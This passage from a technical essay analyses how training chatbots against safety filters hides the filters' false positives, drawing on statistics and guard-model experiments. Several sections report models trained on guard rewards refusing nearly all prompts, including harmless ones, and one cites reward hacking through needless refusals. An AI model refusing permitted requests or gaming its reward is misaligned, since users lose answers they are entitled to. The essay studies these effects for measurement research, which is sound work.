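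Audits of safety filters often have the same bias, because reviewers label every flagged answer but only a small sample of the passed ones. This makes the raw FPR too high, and the same scaling corrects it. But the scaling recovers only the observed FPR, which is 0.45% in both of the worlds above.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose another remedy for missing labels, for cases that decision-makers always treat the same way. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so courts never learn how such a defendant would have behaved. The paper assumes that consistent experts are right and uses their prediction as the missing label. Applied to a chatbot, this would mean assuming that whatever the generator consistently avoids is harmful, and every suppressed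 harmless answer would wrongly count as a correct block. A generator trained on the filter's verdicts avoids what the filter blocks because of that training, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right. The paper leaves to future work the case where experts are consistent because they share misconceptions or biases.

### When the mix of cases changes

Medical researchers also know that a test's accuracy depends on who takes it. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) examined why many tests that seemed promising at first turned out to be worthless. One reason was that the studies of these tests had included too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, a problem later researchers called spectrum bias.

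*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that most mistakes happen near the cutoff. In one of its hypothetical examples, a pregnancy test would seem more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either well into a pregnancy or accompanying a friend, than among women in general, some of whom are only just pregnant. In another, a test for bacterial infection has a recall of 97% and an FPR of 3% when researchers compare patients from two hospital clinics, but a recall of 72% and an FPR of 8% in the general population.

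Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, produced the effect on purpose. They scored several commercial and in-house antibody tests on 856 blood samples, using a laboratory measurement of how well each sample neutralised the virus. They then removed the 241 samples with intermediate values and scored the tests again. Every test looked better, and one test's recall rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

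The antibody tests' FPRs hardly changed, but they were already around 1% or lower, so they had little room to fall. Einhauser and colleagues also chose samples by the laboratory measurement, regardless of each test's result. Training a model on a safety filter's verdicts selects answers by those verdicts, so it can lower the filter's FPR much more.

The usual advice on spectrum bias is to evaluate a test in the population where doctors will use it. This works in medicine because, for example, a pregnancy test doesn't change who is pregnant. The advice doesn't suit a chatbot filter whose verdicts train the generator, because those verdicts change the text the filter will later classify. The observed FPR can therefore be misleading even though it comes from live traffic, where the filter operates.

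Performative prediction studies that feedback. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely and so partly fulfills the prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest route that the route becomes congested. The drivers notice that the prediction was wrong. With a self-censoring generator, a wrong flag does not come true, but the error stays hidden because the generator stops writing the text that would have tested the flag.

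In the basic version of the theory, the data depend only on the current model. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish this from a "stateful" version, in which the data also depend on what came before. Generators fit the stateful version, so a new filter at first receives text that the generator learned to write for the old one.

This gives the old filter an unfair advantage in any comparison on live traffic. In Case B of the earlier example, the filter had a reference FPR of 5% and an observed FPR of 0.49%. Suppose a competing filter has a reference FPR of 2%, and its false positives are on answers that the generator still writes. Its observed FPR will be about 2%, roughly four times the old filter's, even though it wrongly flags fewer than half as many of the reference generator's answers.

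### What is missing from the log

In the court and hospital examples, the cases are on file. The court knows which defendants were detained, and the hospital knows which patients skipped the definitive test. When a model censors itself, it never writes the full answer, so there is no text to label.

| Problem | What the records contain | What they lack | When the records are enough for a correction |
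|---|---|---|---|
| Selective labels | Every defendant | Outcomes for detained defendants | Judges sometimes release similar defendants, and the file covers whatever influenced the decision |
| Verification bias | Every patient and screening result | Definitive results for some patients | Verification doesn't depend on illness among patients with the same recorded data |
| Spectrum bias | The patients in the study | Kinds of patients the study left out | Every relevant kind appears at least sometimes |
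| Performative prediction | Data that arose under the deployed model | Data that would arise under another model | The evaluator knows how the data respond to a change of model |
| Self-censorship | Requests and the answers actually written | Suppressed answers, with their verdicts and labels | The deployed generator still writes such answers sometimes |

The problem can still be framed as one of selective labels by treating each request as a case. The log contains every request, and the missing label is whether the filter would wrongly flag the reference generator's answer to it. But under this framing, the usual corrections fail in two places.

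*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) lists the standard assumptions for learning from such data. Whether a case gets a label must be unrelated to what the label would be, after accounting for all relevant features, recorded or not, and every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label. Training against the filter makes a label go missing because it would have been a flag. The log also doesn't mark the affected requests. A court file records that a defendant was detained, but a vague answer about bleach looks like any other harmless answer, so the operator doesn't know how many labels are missing or what they would have been.

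Chatbot operators are much better placed than courts to find out what their records leave out. A developer who still has a reference generator can run the old requests through it, while a court cannot go back and release a defendant to see what would have happened.

### Reweighting and overlap

If the deployed generator still writes some of the suppressed content, a log can be enough in principle. The trick is to count rare answers more heavily. Each logged answer gets the weight

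w(x, y) = π₀(y | x) / π(y | x),

its probability under the reference generator divided by its probability under the deployed one. In Case B, training had cut the flagged answers tenfold, so each of the 49 harmless answers that the filter still flags gets a weight of 10, and together they count as 490. The 9,913 harmless answers that pass have an average weight of about 0.94 and count as 9,310. The estimate is 490 in 9,800, or 5%, which is the reference FPR.

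This works only if the deployed generator has a non-zero chance of writing every answer that the reference generator might write. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) calls this condition full support; other researchers call it overlap or positivity. The paper proves that when the condition fails, the estimate is off by exactly the expected reward on the options that never appear in the log. If a false positive counts as a reward of 1 and everything else as 0, the estimate is too low by the share of requests whose missing answer the filter would wrongly flag.

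The condition fails in the two-worlds example. The shared answers all have weight 1, and the vague answers have weight 0 because the reference generator never writes them. The estimate is 0.45% in both worlds, which is too low by 0.05 percentage points in World 1 and by 8 points in World 2.

Sachdeva and colleagues use a similar construction to show how badly a learner can do. They imagine that every option in the log earns the lowest possible reward and every option missing from it earns the highest. Even with infinite data, a learner may then choose the options in the log.

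Language models almost never give a text a probability of exactly zero, and under the formula for trained generators, flagged answers remain possible at any finite penalty. Many products do discard unlikely words before sampling, which can make some answers impossible. But even when flagged answers remain possible, a tiny probability makes the reference FPR hard to estimate. Suppose training had cut the flagged answers in Case B a thousandfold. A log of 10,000 answers would then contain 0.5 wrongly flagged answers on average. About 61% of such logs would contain none, giving an estimated reference FPR of zero. In a log with exactly one, that answer would get a weight of 1,000 and the estimate would be roughly 10%. The correct figure is still 5%, and an operator would need millions of answers to get close to it.

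A common way to stabilise such estimates is trimming, which drops the cases where overlap fails. In the two-worlds example, this leaves the 9,000 shared answers and an FPR of 0.5%. That number is correct for those requests but leaves out household chemicals and medicines, where the worlds differ. *DOLCE* (2025) makes the same criticism of trimming in settings where the excluded cases are the ones of interest.

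Differences between decision-makers can also restore overlap. When courts assign judges at random, a more lenient judge might have released a defendant whom another detained, and Chen and colleagues use this to estimate the missing outcomes. An operator could likewise assign requests at random to generators of varying caution, but if all of them learned to avoid the same filter, none may write the full answer. For generators, exact recovery also requires that the chance of the filter flagging a full answer be uncorrelated with how much the choice of generator affects whether that answer appears. Training against the filter creates such a correlation, so the operator could probably estimate only a range of values.

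### Bounds

A range of possible values can still be informative. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity partially identified if the observed data are compatible with more than one value of it. An early version of the idea appeared in survey research. In 1953, Cochran considered what would follow if everyone who hadn't replied had given the same extreme answer, but he dropped the approach because the results were so conservative. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) dates the formal analysis to a 1989 paper by the economist Charles Manski.

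For a yes/no outcome the calculation is short. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) sets it out for hospital patients: fill in every missing outcome with 0 for the lower bound and with 1 for the upper. Let s be the share of requests for which the reference generator's answer is missing from the log, and let r be the FPR on the remaining requests. Then

(1 − s) × r ≤ reference FPR ≤ (1 − s) × r + s.

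In the two-worlds example, s is 10% and r is 0.5%, so the reference FPR lies between 0.45% and 10.45%. Both worlds fall inside this range. The bounds also hold if some of the missing answers are harmful. If all 1,000 were harmful, they would drop out of the calculation and leave 45 in 9,000, or 0.5%.

The width of the range is s, the share of missing answers, and collecting more traffic doesn't narrow it. If only 1% of the answers were missing and the filter had flagged the same 45, the range would run from 0.45% to 1.45%. If half were missing, it would reach 50.45%. Since the log doesn't record s, an operator with no other information can't rule out any value from 0% to 100%. Refusal counts give only a rough idea of s. The weights from the previous calculation are more useful, because their average over a large log is 1 − s, which is 0.9 in the example.

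Extra assumptions can narrow the range. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) assume that average outcomes change only gradually between similar cases, which gives tighter bounds than the data alone allow. Suppose each full answer in the example closely resembles some logged answer, and the operator assumes that their chances of being flagged differ by at most 20 percentage points. If the logged answers have a 0.5% chance of being flagged, the missing ones have at most a 20.5% chance, and the upper bound falls from 10.45% to 2.5%.

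World 2 violates this assumption because the filter there flags 80% of the missing answers. Violations are quite likely when a filter has a sharp threshold, since one added sentence about a toxic gas can turn a pass into a flag, and training has filled the log with answers on the passing side of that threshold. The assumption is easier to defend for the filter's numerical score than for its verdict.

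Knowing how the generator was trained can raise the lower bound instead. If the operator has good reason to think that at least half of the 1,000 missing answers are harmless answers that the generator dropped because this filter flagged them, the count of false positives rises by at least 500. The reference FPR is then at least 5.45%, twelve times the observed rate.

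## Training experiments: models steered away from flagged text

In a training experiment, researchers can steer one version of a model away from flagged text, leave another version alone, and give both the same prompts. If the steering is the only difference between the versions, it caused any differences in their output. A deployment log doesn't allow this comparison because it records the output of only one generator.

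### Three interventions on one model

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind ran an early experiment of this kind on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that continued a given text rather than answering questions. They tried to reduce toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to make someone leave a discussion. They measured it with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that was trained on online comments and scores text from 0 to 1.

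They tried three interventions, alone and combined:

- **Data filtering.** They removed every training document that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.
- **Output selection.** The model wrote up to four continuations, and a separate classifier built on BERT, an older language model, scored them. The system returned the first to score below 0.01 or, failing that, the lowest-scoring one.
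- **Steered decoding.** A simple classifier read the model's internal activations, and an algorithm adjusted those activations during writing to lower the predicted toxicity.

Of the three methods, only data filtering changes what the model learns, so it alone produces self-censorship in the strict sense. The other two have a similar effect on the text that reaches the scoring classifier, but only while they are switched on.

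For the automatic test, each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5.

| Intervention | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Data filtered at 0.2 | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| Data filtered at 0.1 | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| Data filtered at 0.05 | 41% | 17% | 4% |
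| Output selection | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| Steered decoding | 76% | 25% | 5% |
| All three, data filtered at 0.05 | 8% | 1% | 0% |

The scores were already so low that it was unclear whether further reductions would mean anything, so the researchers turned to human raters. They prepared 300 continuations for each setting, and at least three people from a pool of 49 rated each one. Because a random sample would have contained hardly any high-scoring continuations, the researchers oversampled these and corrected for this when averaging. Agreement between raters was only fair (0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect), which is usual for judgements of toxicity.

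The raters confirmed that all the interventions reduced toxicity. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, they found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the interventions got stronger. After strong intervention, most of these continuations were false positives. The scores also became worse at ranking these continuations by toxicity. On toxic prompts, the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings was 0.65 for the original model and 0.13 for the model with the strictest data filter. On non-toxic prompts, it fell from −0.11 to −0.33.

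The samples behind these figures are small. With all three interventions combined, only three rated continuations fell in the top band, too few for a meaningful percentage. Still, the individual examples are fairly convincing as false positives. A tasting note for a Belgian-style ale scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass lessons scored 0.95. Words such as "spiciness" and "spiccato" recur in the published examples, perhaps because their first letters spell an ethnic slur.

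### Why precision fell

The classifier that steered the model was not always the one that scored it, so this does not directly demonstrate a generator learning to avoid a filter's mistakes. In output selection, BERT steered the model and Perspective scored it. Text that both classifiers rated toxic disappeared, and most of what Perspective still flagged was text that BERT had rated low. These disagreements probably include many of Perspective's own errors. This matches Case C, in which training against a related filter removes correct flags faster than wrong ones.

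In the data-filtering experiment, Perspective both filtered the training data and scored the model's output. Penalizing the model for output that Perspective flagged should have left precision roughly unchanged, but filtering differs from such a penalty in two ways. First, Perspective scored whole web documents before training and short continuations afterwards, and a page about beer can pass as a whole even if one sentence from it would score 0.90. Second, the model got no feedback on its own writing, so it wasn't trained to avoid harmless wording that triggers Perspective. Both differences would leave false positives in place while genuine toxicity declined, though the experiment doesn't test either explanation.

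As in Case C, the FPR probably fell along with precision, because flags of every kind became rare. Welbl and colleagues report how often high scores were wrong, but they don't report the FPR, which is how often harmless text got a high score.

### Text about and by marginalized groups

Many of the continuations that were still flagged mentioned particular groups. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model trained with the strictest data filter. One of the researchers read 50 random examples and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

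The filtered models also got worse at modelling text about and by these groups. The measure was loss, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the words that actually come next. Under the strictest filter, loss rose by 34% on the web text most likely to be toxic, as intended, but also by 7% on the text least likely to be. Overall the model performed about as well as an unfiltered one a third of its size. The damage was uneven:

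- The original model had almost identical loss on text about male and female actors (3.412 and 3.414). After filtering, loss rose more for the women.
- Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of the four ethnic groups at first, and suffered the largest increase.
- Loss rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-aligned English, although it was already higher there.

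The classifier's scores suggest why. Perspective scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, against 15.4% of the others, so a data filter based on it would discard more of that dialect. Some of the high-scoring tweets may have been toxic. But when the original model continued tweets in each dialect, human raters rated the continuations similarly toxic (averages of 0.11 and 0.10), while Perspective rated those in African-American English as markedly more toxic.

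Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern in a different model, GPT-2, with a partly different set of methods: fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, two ways of steering the model while it wrote, and picking the least toxic of ten outputs. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. As they strengthened the steering in the other method, perplexity on African-American English rose from about three times the level for White-aligned English to almost 400 times.

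Crowdworkers also compared continuations of 100 tweets, half in each dialect. Every steered model was more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English. A user would probably think the chatbot didn't understand them, and no block or refusal would appear in a log.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled data. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments target minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and identity words as signs of toxicity. A model steered by that classifier, or fine-tuned on the same labels, then avoids them. This is the best early evidence that a generator inherits its filter's errors, but it rests on a match between what the classifier wrongly flags and what the model avoids. A more direct test would repeat the steering with a less biased classifier and check whether the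 damage shrank. Part of the overall rise in perplexity came from the difference between the comments used for steering and the tweets used for testing.

The bias persists. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model had a higher false positive rate on African-American English at nearly every threshold, and *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes identity mentions as a systematic source of false positives.

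Loss and perplexity can also miss suppressed content almost entirely. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter lets each unwanted document through with probability at least ε, it can raise the loss per token by at most

−ln(ε) / n,

where n is the length of the document in tokens. Suppose a filter rejects every text that mentions a female actor, except for one in 100 million. On a 100-token document the loss rises by at most 0.18 per token, which is small beside the original 3.4. Yet the model would practically never mention a female actor again. A large gap in loss is therefore evidence of lost coverage, but a small gap is weak evidence against it.

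### Guard models as a reward

Since then, developers have moved from toxicity classifiers to guard models, and from filtering data to rewarding a generator for answers the guard passes. In the main experiments, the guard scored only answers to harmful prompts, so any new refusals of harmless requests are a side effect of training on the harmful ones.

The spillover can be very large. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* experiment described earlier, a reward based only on the guard's verdicts led the model to refuse nearly everything. The same happened with visible reasoning switched on, where refusals rose from 6.5% to 95.2%. If that figure covers the whole test set, the model refused at least 104 of the 210 benign prompts. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed, going from 65.6% to 66.3% on a mathematics competition and from a 13.7% to an 11.7% win rate on a test of general chat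 quality. A developer who relied on benchmarks like these could easily have missed that the model had become nearly useless on sensitive topics.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem with a different filter in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model according to harm scores from OpenAI's Moderation API. When they trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon stopped rising, the answers became very short, and the model started refusing harmless and ambiguous requests too. To counter this, they mixed in harmless prompts and scored the answers to those with a separate model that measures helpfulness.

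Lee and colleagues provide the most detailed figures. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards, then counted refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They did two runs per reward, changing only the random seed.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Llama refusals | Qwen refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.7% | 17.9% |
| Judge's probability | 25.6%, 15.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% |
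| Same, but GPT-4o mini decides uncertain cases | 49.7%, 39.3% | 74.3%, 17.7% |
| GPT-4o mini decides every case | 29.7%, 31.5% | 19.2%, 15.5% |
| Judge's probability, plus helpfulness on other prompts | 42.8%, 22.9% | 70.2%, 26.6% |
| WildGuard's probability | 59.1%, 19.6% | not run |

All of these rewards also penalised refusals on harmless and general prompts, which made up 60% of the training set. Qwen's refusals still roughly tripled in one of the two runs that used the judge's probability and quadrupled in the other, while Llama's fell in both.

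Qwen's result is hard to explain if the generator just copies its filter's false positives, because Qwen raised no confident false alarms on human-labelled benign answers. One possible explanation for the refusals is the reward, which was one minus the probability of harm. An answer with a probability of 0.3 therefore lost reward even though a filter with an ordinary threshold would not have flagged it. Another is that a model that learns to refuse harmful prompts may start refusing anything that looks like them, however the judge would have scored the answer.

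Refusals based only on this resemblance deprive users of answers but don't hide any filter errors, because the filter would have passed those answers. To count these refusals, a researcher would have to run the judge on the original model's answers to the same 1,319 prompts.

The runs with GPT-4o mini come closer to testing whether a filter's mistakes carry over. Human labels showed that GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 58.1% of the harmless answers in the judge's uncertain range. When it took over those cases, Llama's refusals of harmless prompts rose by about 24 percentage points in both runs, as one would expect if the generator learned from the false alarms. But when GPT-4o mini decided every case, and so made the same mistakes, refusals hardly differed from the original model's. The two Qwen runs with shared judging also ended far apart from each other. The false alarms may well have contributed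 to the extra refusals, but these results don't isolate their effect.

How a developer combines the rewards can determine whether a wrongly flagged answer scores better than a refusal. Under the hybrid reward from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, it scores no better. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* gives up to 0.5 points for a safe answer to a sensitive prompt and 1 point for complying. If these points are simply added, a full answer that the guard wrongly flags scores 1, more than the 0.5 for a safe refusal. A full answer that the guard passes scores 1.5, so there is still some pressure on the generator to soften its answers. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) limits drift from the starting model on benign prompts only. In the formula for trained generators, this is like applying β only where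 over-refusal would do damage.

### Partial answers and refusal counts

A low refusal count doesn't show that users still get good answers, because a reward can make answers worse without making the model refuse. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama with the judge's probability as the reward, it refused fewer harmless prompts than before. But on ordinary instructions, another model rated its answers better than the untrained version's in only 22.7% and 34.1% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change.

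OpenAI's safe-completion training makes refusal counts even less useful as evidence, because it deliberately replaces refusals with partial answers. Yuan and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture and the same amount of safety training, one trained to decide when to refuse and the other to be as helpful as the policy allows. They gave both models about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and graded the helpfulness of the responses from 1 to 4, where 1 is a bare refusal, 2 is safety advice, 3 is a partial answer or a useful alternative, and 4 is a full answer.

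The safe-completion model scored slightly higher on benign and ambiguous prompts and more than a point higher on malicious ones. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, also favored the safe-completion model, finding its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. They rated the two models similarly for safety. For most users, this training is probably better than training to refuse.

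But this training can reduce refusals and raise average helpfulness while giving users fewer full answers. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 harmless requests and fully answers 80, for an average helpfulness score of 3.4. After training, it refuses none, fully answers 60 and partially answers 40. Its average rises to 3.6, but 20 people who used to get a full answer now get a partial one. If a filter would have flagged those 20 full answers, its observed false positive rate falls too. The published averages don't rule this out.

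Yuan and colleagues also average helpfulness only over answers that an automatic grader labels safe. This leaves out full, harmless answers that the grader wrongly labels unsafe, which are the most important cases for studying a filter's errors. If a model stops writing such answers, its safety score rises and its helpfulness score doesn't fall. Excluding answers labeled unsafe made sense for their purpose, since they didn't want to reward harmful detail, but it makes the measure unsuitable for counting suppressed harmless answers.

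Even deciding what counts as a refusal becomes difficult. One person might count GPT-5's reply in the fireworks example as a refusal because it opens with an apology, while another might count it as an answer because it goes on to offer help. Replies from the older model, o3, were easier to classify because it answered the request in full and flatly refused a blunter wording of it.

In the controlled pair, changing the training target changed the answers. The comparison doesn't measure how much harmless content either model withholds, because both had safety training and so neither can serve as a reference generator.

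### Training in the other direction

If self-censorship hides a filter's errors, training a model to refuse less should reveal some of them. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) include a relevant comparison among the baselines for a new training method. They trained a second version of Llama-3.1-8B, rewarding answers that were safe and didn't refuse needlessly. They then applied the same filter, Llama Guard 4, to both the original and the retrained model and counted refusals on harmless prompts, including blocks by the filter.

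| | Without filter | With filter | Added by filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard, original model | 45.3% | 48.7% | 3.4 points |
| OR-Bench-Hard, retrained model | 11.9% | 20.7% | 8.8 points |
| FORTRESS benign prompts, original model | 6.0% | 11.0% | 5.0 points |
| FORTRESS benign prompts, retrained model | 5.2% | 9.2% | 4.0 points |

On OR-Bench-Hard, the unchanged filter appeared to add more than twice as many refusals once the model answered freely. Some of the increase occurred because the filter can add a refusal only where the model answers, and the retrained model answered many more requests. But the filter also blocked a larger share of the answers, about 10.0% of the retrained model's (8.8 of 88.1) compared with 6.2% of the original model's (3.4 of 54.7). This suggests that the filter makes mistakes more often on the requests the original model refused.

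On the FORTRESS prompts, the added cost fell slightly. The original model refused few of these prompts, so retraining could reveal few hidden false positives, and the small drop doesn't contradict the explanation. The filter also read the prompts as well as the answers, so some of its blocks didn't depend on what the model wrote.

These experiments are good evidence that training changes how often a filter's errors show up, but they don't reliably show how large the effect is in current products. The models trained on guard verdicts had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and some of the rewards were cruder than a developer would use for a product. In one setting that Lee and colleagues tested, changing only the random seed changed the refusal rate from 59.1% to 19.6%.

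Larger models may be less prone to the problem. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer questions about images, using a simple rule that favoured refusals. The share of outputs that exploited the rule, for instance by refusing a harmless question, fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters but was still 18.3% at 32 billion. The rule was also much cruder than a guard model.

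Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives limited evidence of the reverse effect in a commercial model. Gemini 2.0 had refused a wide variety of harmless requests, so Google trained its successor to engage with them more. This could lower the model's automated safety scores, but when staff reviewed the flagged content by hand, they found that the drops in score overwhelmingly came from either false positives or violations that weren't egregious. Google doesn't say how many were false positives, so the review supports the direction of the effect but gives no estimate of its size.

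## Comparison tests: one filter on text from different sources

A comparison test runs an unchanged filter over texts from different writers. If the filter flags a larger share of one writer's harmless texts than another's, its FPR varies with the writer. Ideally, the writers answer the same requests and the same annotators judge every text by the same standard. In practice, the requests, the length of the texts and the share of harmful ones often differ between writers too, and any of these differences can be mistaken for an effect of authorship.

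### Answers from different models

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 33 to 69 answers from each of ten chatbots. The chatbots were responding to harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, combined with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safety training). Llama-Guard, the first of Meta's guard models, scored 44.4 on answers from Llama 2 and 74.6 on answers from Koala. WildGuard's scores ranged from 80.0 to 94.5 across the ten chatbots.

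These scores are F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + wrong flags + missed harmful items).

A perfect filter scores 1, or 100 on the scale used here. The formula leaves out the harmless items that the filter correctly passes, so F1 depends on the share of items that are harmful. For example, a filter with a recall of 65% and an FPR of 10% scores 75.7 if 60% of the answers are harmful, and 43.6 if 7% are. That gap is about as wide as Llama-Guard's, although the filter's recall and FPR are the same in both cases.

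The share of harmful answers probably explains much of the spread in the experiment too. Eight of the nine guards had their lowest F1 on Llama 2's answers, although different organisations built them using different training text. If Llama 2 refused most of the requests, it gave few harmful answers, and a handful of wrong flags would have been enough to lower every guard's score. Unfamiliar writing is a poor explanation for Llama-Guard in particular, because Meta trained it on answers from its own Llama models. Llama-Guard's calibration error, the average gap between a filter's confidence and how often it is right, was also lower on Llama 2's answers (10.5 points) than on any other chatbot's.

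F1 can even get worse while the FPR improves. In Case B of the earlier invented example, training against the filter's flags cut the observed FPR from 5% to 0.49%, but F1 fell from 41 to 34. In Case A, where training removed only real harm, F1 fell to 7 although the filter's error rates barely changed. A low F1 on a cautious model's answers therefore doesn't show that the filter makes more mistakes on them.

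F1 is more informative when several filters classify the same items. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained one filter design on three different sets of requests. On ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to a chatbot, the version trained on ToxicChat scored 83.7 and the other two scored 69.3 and 70.4. The harmful share was the same for all three, so the gap must come from their errors. The version trained on similar text made fewer errors, or errors that lowered F1 less. Liu and colleagues suspect that the same holds for answers, since guards trained on several models' answers seemed to work better when a different model wrote the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a similar pattern, in which a judge loses accuracy when it moves to another model's outputs.

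A smaller test in the same paper is more relevant to cautious generators. Liu and colleagues sent the adversarial requests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 and measured each guard's calibration error on the answers. The error was 0.0 for all nine guards on GPT-4's answers and for six of them on Claude 2's, but it reached 39.1 points on GPT-3.5's. The attacks had mostly failed against GPT-4 and Claude 2, which refused in plain terms, and plain refusals are easy to classify. Testing only on GPT-4's answers would have made the guards look almost faultless. GPT-4 was right to refuse these requests because they were harmful, so the test doesn't count suppressed harmless answers. But a model that refuses harmless requests also gives the filter refusals that are easy to classify.

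### False-positive rates by data set

Liu and colleagues also report FPRs for three generations of Meta's guard, but by data set rather than by chatbot. The FPR is calculated only from harmless items, so it avoids the main weakness of F1.

| Harmless items | Llama-Guard | Llama-Guard 2 | Llama-Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest requests | 15.2% | 7.6% | 2.8% |
| WildGuardMix answers | 0.8% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
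| BeaverTails answers | 8.5% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| SafeRLHF answers | 16.6% | 21.3% | 17.7% |
| HarmBench answers | 12.9% | 19.3% | 35.3% |

The share of harmless answers that Llama-Guard 3 flags varies tenfold between test sets. Two of the sets suggest that differences between the models that wrote the answers don't explain this. SafeRLHF and BeaverTails share the same requests. Alpaca-7B, a small model, wrote the BeaverTails answers, and the same model and two of its relatives wrote the SafeRLHF answers. Yet Llama-Guard 3 flagged 4.0% of the harmless answers in one set and 17.7% in the other. Either fairly small differences between related models have a large effect, or the annotators of the two sets used different standards for what counts as harmful. I would guess the second, partly because annotators often disagree about this kind of material.

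HarmBench probably produces the highest rate because all its requests are harmful, and these guards react to the request even when they are supposed to judge the answer. Liu and colleagues showed this reaction by replacing each of 200 answers with a single space. Llama-Guard 3 gave the blank answer an average 62.9% probability of being safe when the request was harmless, and 16.4% when it was harmful. A generator's caution hides fewer of the errors made by a filter like this, because the filter may still flag a vague answer to a harmless question that sounds alarming, which leaves the false positive in the log.

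From the first version of the guard to the third, the FPR on XSTest requests fell from 15.2% to 2.8%, while the FPR on HarmBench answers rose from 12.9% to 35.3%. A developer who tracked only one of these sets would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

### Television scripts by people and by models

Human writers haven't been through safety training, so their text can serve as another baseline. Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) used television scripts for this comparison in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*. They collected up to three synopses for each of the 1,392 episodes in the first seasons of 100 popular shows. They replaced most of the characters' names and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write scripts from the synopses. Then they ran these scripts and 81 real ones through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter that developers can call directly.

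| Source | Scripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 81 | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6,618 | 18.6% |
| GPT-4 | 3,309 | 17.2% |

Length could account for the whole gap, so the gap is not strong evidence that the models avoid what the filter would flag. Real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while the generated ones averaged 576 in a pilot test, even with a prompt chosen to make them long. Suppose the endpoint flags a script whenever it would flag any 576-word stretch of it, and that the stretches are independent. At the generated scripts' rate of 18.6% per stretch, it would flag more than 98% of texts as long as a real script. On the same assumptions, the 69.1% rate for real scripts implies only about 6% per stretch, so the endpoint would flag human writing less often than generated writing of the same length.

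Neither assumption is safe, because violent scenes cluster in violent shows and a long text may dilute the score of one bad scene. The generated scripts also compress a whole episode's plot into a few hundred words, which puts the alarming events closer together. The repeated runs created a smaller imbalance. Because the endpoint's results varied from run to run, the researchers tested each real script 60 times and each generated one 20 times. If a single flag was enough to count, the real scripts had three times as many chances to be flagged.

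A less prominent result is harder to explain by length. The endpoint flagged prompts containing the longest synopses, which describe an episode scene by scene, more often than the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them. A faithful script should contain all the events in its synopsis, so GPT-4 probably softened some or left them out. Mahomed and colleagues didn't check how closely the scripts followed the synopses, and GPT-4 may have left out a murder just to keep a script short. Still, this comparison holds the story fixed, unlike the comparison with real scripts.

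Real scripts also scored high for sexual content, while generated ones scored much lower. Romance was among the lowest-scoring genres for GPT-3.5, so the researchers suggested that OpenAI had tuned the model to avoid sexual material.

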